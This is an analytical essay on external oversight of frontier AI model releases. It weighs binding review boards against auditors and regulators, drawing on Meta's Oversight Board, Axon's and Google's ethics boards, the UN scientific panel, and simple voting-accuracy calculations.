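Supporters of a binding external board argue that managers gain when their company releases a model, so outsiders who do not share that gain should judge its risks better. They conclude that outsiders should decide on releases, provided that enough qualified outsiders exist and that a contract or law can make the company obey them. Each step of this argument is open to a serious objection.

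### From incentives to a binding vote

A successful launch brings in revenue and raises the value of managers' shares. But a disastrous one would hurt them, and some have been cautious even without an outside veto. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic withheld its Mythos model because of cybersecurity risks. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, acknowledges that people regard the Mythos decision as an attempt to be responsible. She worries that the public then relies on a few executives, and that its safety depends on who is in charge.

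Even a careful executive may accept more risk than the public would, because the company bears only part of the harm. Suppose a wrongful release does society 99 times as much harm as a wrongful delay. By the formula used earlier for the hold default, the public would want a model held if the probability of serious harm was above 1%. If the company would bear a tenth of the harm from a wrongful release but all the harm from a wrongful delay, its threshold is about 9%. Managers who faithfully served the company would therefore release a model with a 5% probability of serious harm, while the public would want it held.

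Outsiders may have the opposite bias and be too cautious. If they approve a model that causes a disaster, everyone will know, but few people will blame them for the benefits lost when they block one. They also know less about the model than its builders. Schuett and colleagues add that a company's own teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on the board to do so. A board can guard against excessive caution by giving written reasons for every refusal, and against careless developers by sending back weak risk assessments. Neither measure would give the board the builders' knowledge, so the case for outsiders is stronger on how much risk to accept than on how a model works.

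The supply of qualified people is a bigger problem. According to Hatheway, most researchers who can evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them, and nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector. One answer is that board members only have to judge tests that other people run, which a nuclear-safety engineer or an epidemiologist could learn to do. Schuett and colleagues also suggest giving an outside expert a temporary vote on a particular issue. That would fill a gap in the board's knowledge, but the expert might cast the deciding vote, which would give whoever chose the expert influence over the outcome.

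Enforcement depends on what the company loses by disobeying. If a delay would cost a developer $500 million and breaking the contract would cost it $100 million, the developer would lose less by releasing anyway and paying the damages. The contract could set a higher penalty, or a law could make the board's approval a condition of release, much as federal regulations require board approval for research on human subjects. Pressure from staff and investors can still override a board's clear legal right, as OpenAI's directors found when they dismissed Sam Altman.

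### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created its Oversight Board after a series of scandals, including accusations that its carelessness had contributed to the massacre of the Rohingya in Myanmar. The Board decides whether particular posts should stay up. Schuett and colleagues surveyed AI ethics boards in 2023 and found no other that could make binding decisions. This makes it the best available test of the argument, although a post is much easier to judge than a frontier model.

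#### Money

Meta funds its Oversight Board through an independent trust, which funds a separate company that hires the members. Meta, then called Facebook, said that people had urged it to make the Board independent and that an independent trust was one way to do this (Facebook, 2019). MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* lists the payments: $130 million at the launch in 2020, $150 million in 2022, and a commitment in 2024 of at least $30 million a year for three years. In May 2026 the Board's co-chair announced enough further money to run it through 2028 but did not give the amount (Carozza, in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board With Additional Funding*).

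The trust is irrevocable, so Meta cannot take back its money after a ruling it dislikes. But Meta can decline to pay more, and the members know when the current funding runs out. A permanent fund would remove that pressure, but the trust would need $750 million to spend $30 million a year indefinitely, assuming returns of 4% a year after inflation.

#### Appointments and terms

Meta appoints the trustees, and the trustees appoint the Board's members. A formation committee chose the first members. Since then, a committee of the Board has selected candidates after reviewing their qualifications and running background checks, and the public can suggest names. Members work part-time, reportedly for six-figure pay. Kenji Yoshino, a law professor at New York University who sits on the Board, said on a podcast that he went through what felt like 12 rounds of interviews (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino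 (2026), in *Scaling Laws*).

The Oversight Board's charter (2023) allows members up to three terms of three years each. The terms are staggered so that members do not all leave together. Co-chairs can lead the Board for at most six years, as the Board explained when two of its first co-chairs reached that limit.

Renewal is a weak point in this arrangement. The trustees, whom Meta chose, oversee the approval of renewals, so a member who wants to stay has a reason to avoid displeasing them. There is no public sign that Meta has used this influence, and the co-chairs insist that the company could not fire members over decisions it disliked (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, in *Why Don't All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?*). A release review board could avoid the problem by giving each member a single nine-year term, which would allow the same maximum service without renewals.

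#### Votes and conflicts

Panels of five members prepare the Oversight Board's case decisions, which a majority of the full Board must then approve. The Oversight Board (2026) reported 20 members in July, so the full Board could split ten to ten. As of 2023, the bylaws required a majority of the members present and barred proxy voting. Members could abstain on other matters but not in case deliberations, so they could not avoid a controversial ruling that way.

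The charter also requires members to be free of actual or perceived conflicts of interest that could compromise their judgment, which is close to the reasonable-observer test for arbitrators. This requirement is easier to meet on a board that reviews posts, because few members could profit from a decision about one video. On a release review board, the same requirement could exclude anyone who owned the developer's shares.

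#### A binding power with narrow limits

The bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025) describe its purpose as protecting free expression through decisions on "important pieces of content" and advisory opinions on Meta's policies. Only the decisions on individual posts are binding. Meta must respond to the Board's recommendations within 60 days but need not follow them.

The hardest test of the binding power came in 2023, when the Board told Meta to remove a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his political opponents. Yoshino said members "did hold our breath", because Hun Sen could have retaliated by expelling Facebook from the country. Meta removed the video but did not follow the Board's separate recommendation to suspend Hun Sen's account.

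By July 2026, the Board had issued more than 200 decisions and 300 recommendations. By its own count, Meta had adopted about 75% of the recommendations at least in part. Yoshino thinks the recommendations have mattered more than the rulings, many of which corrected obvious mistakes that Meta would have admitted anyway. Klonick, who studied the Board's creation from inside the company, said senior people at Meta who had once opposed the Board had changed their minds. Meta's own report calls the Board an "industry-leading model" (Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*).

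This record is evidence that outsiders can notice things a company has missed. It is weaker evidence that they can stop a company from doing something it badly wants to do, since Meta may have adopted the recommendations it found least burdensome. In January 2025, without consulting the Board, Meta ended its fact-checking programmes and relaxed its rules on posts about immigrants and LGBT people. The Board's co-chair said the changes came as a surprise. A coalition of more than 250 advocates and organisations urged the members to resign together, according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta's Oversight Board to resign in protest*. The members stayed, and the Board later criticised the changes to fact-checking.

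Meta's agreement never gave the Board a vote on general policy, so Meta did not break it. An AI developer could bypass a release review board in the same way, for instance by calling a new model an update or using it internally. To prevent this, the charter would need to define a release by the new things people can do with a model, and let the board decide disputed cases.

### Google's council and Axon's board

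Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in 2019 and shut it down about a week later. The council had eight members, was to meet four times a year and planned to publish summaries of its discussions. Employees petitioned against two members, including Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, whose statements on transgender rights and immigration they opposed. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned on Twitter in protest at how Google had set up the council.

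The dispute over James was about her opinions, so a conflict-of-interest rule would not have prevented it. Because Google had picked the members itself, each appointment looked like the company's endorsement. Schuett and colleagues recommend a formation committee with enough time and expertise to choose the first members. Such a committee might have appointed the same people, but it could have consulted employees first and given reasons that were not Google's.

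Axon kept its ethics board for three years. Its directors appointed the first members, who received $5,000 a year, another $5,000 for each meeting they attended, and travel expenses. A member who went to both official meetings in a year earned $15,000. A separate group, the Policing Project, provided staff and drafted the reports.

The board had money and outside help but could not require Axon to consult it before announcing a product. Nine members resigned in 2022 after Axon announced its school drones without asking the board first. The company paused the project within days.

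Resigning from Axon's board probably did more than another critical report would have, but members can resign only once. The council that replaced the board comments on a limited number of products. A release review board would have better protection if its charter required the developer to submit every model and set a penalty for announcing a launch before the board had voted.

Neither Google's board nor Axon's could make binding decisions, so they don't show whether such decisions work. Google's experience is relevant to how members should be chosen, and Axon's to the danger of giving members no guaranteed role.

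### What members of the Oversight Board propose

Yoshino and his fellow Board member Ronaldo Lemos want AI companies to accept independent bodies that rule on specific decisions. In Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, they ask for:

- decisions that bind the company, with a public response to any advice that does not;
- funding that the company cannot take back;
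- fixed, staggered terms, with removal only for cause;
- members from different regions and cultures, chosen by the body itself;
- published reasons, based on standards the company cannot change for convenience.

Some writers argue that legislation is essential but too slow to work alone. They also criticise Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust for its secrecy and its trustees' one-year terms.

#### Letting a board choose its successors

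Appointments can give a developer control of a board without any dismissals. Suppose a five-member board has staggered three-year terms, with two seats up for renewal in the first year, two in the second and one in the third. If the developer fills each seat as it becomes vacant, it will have chosen a majority within two years. With six-year terms and evenly spaced vacancies, this would take about three and a half years. If the members choose their own successors, the developer will never gain a majority through appointments.

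A board that fills its own seats can become insular, because members will tend to pick people who think as they do. It can also deadlock over appointments. If a five-member board loses one member and the other four are split evenly over how cautious to be, they may also split over the successor. An outside authority should make the appointment if the board has not done so by a deadline, as the International Chamber of Commerce does when a party fails to name an arbitrator.

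The standard a board applies may be harder to protect from the developer than the board's membership. Meta's Oversight Board can use international human rights law, which governments wrote and Meta cannot amend. No comparable body of law specifies how large a risk of catastrophe is acceptable. A release review board might therefore have to apply the developer's own risk thresholds, so its charter should prevent the developer from relaxing them while a model is under review.

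#### A body that wants more work

In *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026), Suzanne Nossel, another member of Meta's board, also draws on her experience there to assess what effective AI oversight would require. The title alludes to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast before they passed the Sirens because he knew he would want to steer towards them. A company with a binding board likewise accepts the constraint before it has a profitable model waiting for release. Yoshino and Lemos also cite Nossel's criticism that Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models has no enforcement mechanism and does not recognise users' rights.

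On 1 October 2026, the whole Oversight Board addressed AI developers in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right*.

All these writers belong to the Oversight Board, which wants a larger role. It plans to issue guidance for the whole industry (Oversight Board's *What We're Working on Next*), and in July it published its own tests of ten AI models. At that point no company other than Meta had publicly shown interest in working with it, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*. Meta has so far declined to let the Board take on other companies (Engadget's *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet*). Outside work would bring the Board credibility and new sources of money.

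This interest, which Yoshino and Lemos disclose, is a reason for caution, but some of Yoshino's most useful remarks go against it. He told Frazier and Klonick that if the Board were starting again, Meta should not be its only source of funds. He had asked other technology companies to join, but they refused because they worried about confidentiality, did not want to give a competitor the credit, and could read the Board's published opinions for free.

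A shared AI board would have the same difficulties unless several developers founded and paid for it together. It would need fewer experts, since six developers with separate seven-member boards would require 42 members, while a shared pool of 15 could supply panels of five. But Yoshino does not want one body to have authority over the whole industry, and any mistaken belief about safety within the pool could affect its reviews of every developer.

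His view that recommendations have mattered more than rulings is hard to reconcile with the demand for binding power. The difference between posts and models may explain this. Meta can still delete a harmful post after a week and improve its rules for the next one, but a developer that has published a dangerous model's weights cannot recall them, however good the advice it receives afterwards.

### The dispute over the UN's scientific panel

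The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty expert members. It reports on evidence and has no say over releases. Governments appointed the members from a shortlist drawn up by the Secretary-General. Five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden accept the members' integrity but argue that the panel did not establish its independence from industry or governments in its first report (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, 2026).

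The report named its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. It did not give the amounts or conditions, or include declarations of the members' interests. Tucker and colleagues compare three ways of handling such declarations. The European Medicines Agency publishes each member's form in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and in reports, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has a standing committee review them confidentially. Tucker and colleagues prefer the fully public approach, but they also want a standing conflict-of-interest committee with recusal rules, because disclosure alone leaves a conflicted member in place.

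Tucker and colleagues also object to how the panel handled disagreement. Its report presented a broad consensus and noted only that no member endorsed every point. They want the panel to state what level of agreement counts as consensus and to set out competing views where there is no consensus.

A scientific panel can handle deadlock by publishing both opinions, because its product is a report. A release review board has to decide whether a model is released, and publishing both opinions does not settle that. Published dissents would still give an outside authority or a court something to review, and would show whether a model had passed easily or by one vote. Members who fear retaliation from a developer or a government may vote less freely if their names are attached, so a board could publish the reasons immediately and the names after a year or two.

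Tucker and colleagues also point out that the panel warned against developers assessing their own systems but then relied heavily on evidence from developers. Financially independent members would not have solved this. In the earlier calculation with shared evidence, most unsafe releases came from misleading reports, so a release review board's budget should cover its own tests.

Virginia Dignum, one of the critics, served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, as the article discloses.

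### Who represents the public

Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, begins with Altman's remark that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's agency. She objects that nobody elected him to make that trade. She cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development, and argues that any system of governance must be representative, transparent and accountable.

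The poll is evidence that the public wants someone other than the companies to set standards, but it does not show whom people would trust to do it. Officials answer to voters only indirectly, and experts on a private board do not answer to them at all.

Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* proposes an independent layer of accountability in the public interest, separate from both corporate self-regulation and state enforcement. One company or administration could not capture such a layer as easily. But it would lack a company's control over the model and a government's power to punish, so its influence would depend on access and publicity.

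### The case against an outside veto

Companies have commercial reasons to refuse a binding board, and the law may limit how much authority they can hand over, as Schuett and colleagues note. Companies such as TikTok that had considered a board like Meta's told Klonick they did not need one because their reputations were not suffering as badly as Meta's. Yoshino expects AI developers to wait for a crisis of their own before setting up a board.

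A more principled version of the objection is that a company's directors answer to shareholders and courts for a bad launch, while the members of an outside board may answer to nobody. Schuett and colleagues accept that a board with real power would need oversight, and they mention a central body that could supervise several boards. But that body would have the same problem unless it answered to a legislature or a court.

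Altman's remark about agency leads to a further argument, that a few outsiders should not stop millions of willing adults from using a product. This argument has some force when the users bear the risk themselves, but it is much weaker when the feared harm is a cyberattack or an engineered disease, because many of the victims would never have used the model.

American officials mainly object to delay. Austin recounts that an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, said the country "absolutely" needed to win the race to superintelligence, and that President Trump threatened the leading developers with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow down. A board that held back a major model could therefore bring political trouble on the developer. Competition law may also be an obstacle. The companies call it the biggest barrier to coordinating on safety,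 and rivals that agreed to obey one board's refusals might appear to have agreed to restrict supply.

Scholars have raised doubts about competence and timing. Frazier and colleagues say AI decisions are harder than most decisions about posts, and Frazier thinks it would be incredibly difficult to find people with the necessary expertise, time and resources. He adds that only 3.3% of Americans pay for an AI subscription, so the worst problems may not have appeared yet, and a board designed now could have the wrong remit. A charter can address this by requiring a review of the remit every two years, as long as the developer cannot narrow the remit alone.

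Critics of Meta's board also complain that it hears only a tiny fraction of disputes. This matters less for AI releases, since a developer launches few major models. Speed is a greater concern, because the Board's decisions can take months (*Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet*) and a developer might lose its lead in that time.

The last worry is that a private board helps a company avoid regulation by making it look responsible. Yoshino said he had seen no evidence that Meta's board had shielded the company, and noted that the European Union had still passed the Digital Services Act. He is not a neutral witness, but the Act is a counterexample. The effect could still be stronger in the United States, where Congress has passed much less regulation.

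### Auditors or a regulator instead

Hatheway would focus on testing, done by a network of research institutes at universities and nonprofits. The institutes would have their own computing power and funding from government and philanthropy, and they would test models before and after release and publish the results. They would not vote, so they could not deadlock, and a scientist with a conflict of interest could leave a study without affecting a vote.

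Publication alone may not stop a release, however. Similarly, Hatheway thought the government review that the White House was then considering would not be meaningful oversight if it had no consequences. She compares AI with medicine, where companies test their own drugs under rules set by the Food and Drug Administration. Her institutes would supply the evidence, but somebody else would still have to decide whether a release goes ahead.

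A public regulator has the clearest authority to do that. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, argued in The Economist in 2024 that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit and that governments had to regulate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up the Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting, and they say they modelled it on the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. Austin argues that the brokers' body works because a public regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The new authority has no such supervisor.

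Regulators can also have conflicts of interest. Andrew Ferguson chairs the FTC, which is investigating several AI companies, and Trump has also appointed him to a task force that manages the government's relations with them. Tucker and colleagues describe another danger. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce used an export-control directive to make Anthropic disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. It followed no statutory process when it imposed the suspension or when it lifted it 18 days later. The episode showed that a government can stop a model faster than any board could, and with fewer safeguards.

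A private board backed by a regulator would combine some of these advantages. The board would make the first decision, and the regulator could enforce it, replace members who broke the rules, and hear appeals. But a regulator hostile to delay could overturn every hold. A statute could reduce this risk by letting the regulator reverse a hold only for stated reasons that a court could review.

### Three ways to fill the seats

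Most of these writers pay more attention to independence than to deadlock. Schuett and colleagues mention conflicts of interest but not ties, and Yoshino and Lemos mention neither ties nor recusal. Tucker and colleagues come closest to addressing both, with their recusal rules and threshold for consensus. Yet the choice of members strongly affects how often a board will need such rules.

| Members | Likely conflicts of interest | Likely deadlocks |
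|---|---|---|
| Experts only | Past jobs, research funding, hopes of future work | Few ties if all read the same evidence; recusals may cost the board its quorum |
| Nominees of each interest | Loyalty to whoever appointed them | Ties if the sides are equal; blocked appointments |
| Experts and members of the public | As above for the experts; few financial ties among people chosen by lot | Fewer vacancies, because public members are easy to replace |

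A board of experts should understand the evidence best, but many of them will have ties to developers, and similar training may lead them to make the same mistakes. They also cannot determine from technical knowledge alone whether a 1% risk of a serious accident is worth taking.

When interested parties nominate members, the conflicts of interest are obvious from the start. Suppose the developer chooses two members who always approve, its critics choose two who always refuse, and a neutral fifth member is right 70% of the time. She decides every case, so the board is also right 70% of the time, compared with 83.7% for five independent members who are each as accurate as she is. If she is ill or has to step aside, every vote ties. Real nominees would be less rigid, but a board like this should choose its fifth member and her alternate with particular care.

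Adding members of the public to a board can reduce the influence of a biased expert, even if they are individually less accurate than the experts. Suppose a board has three experts who are each right 70% of the time and adds two public members who are each right 60% of the time. If all five vote independently and without bias, the majority is right 78.1% of the time, almost the same as the 78.4% for the three experts alone. But if one of the experts always votes to release, the chance of releasing an unsafe model is 51% on the board of three and about 44% on the board of five. Adding two unbiased experts instead would lower it to 34.8%, if the board could find them.

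Public members could be nominated by campaign groups or chosen by lottery. Campaign groups may send someone who knows the subject, but some of them depend on industry money. A lottery avoids this problem and makes it hard to pack the board. People chosen by lot would need training, pay and enough time to question the experts, or they might follow whoever spoke most confidently. Some may also have a small indirect stake in a developer through a pension fund, so the board would need to decide how large a stake a member can have and still vote.

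On a mixed board, recusal can change the balance between the groups. If an expert steps aside and a member of the public takes her place, the experts lose their majority. Each alternate should therefore come from the same group as the member she replaces.
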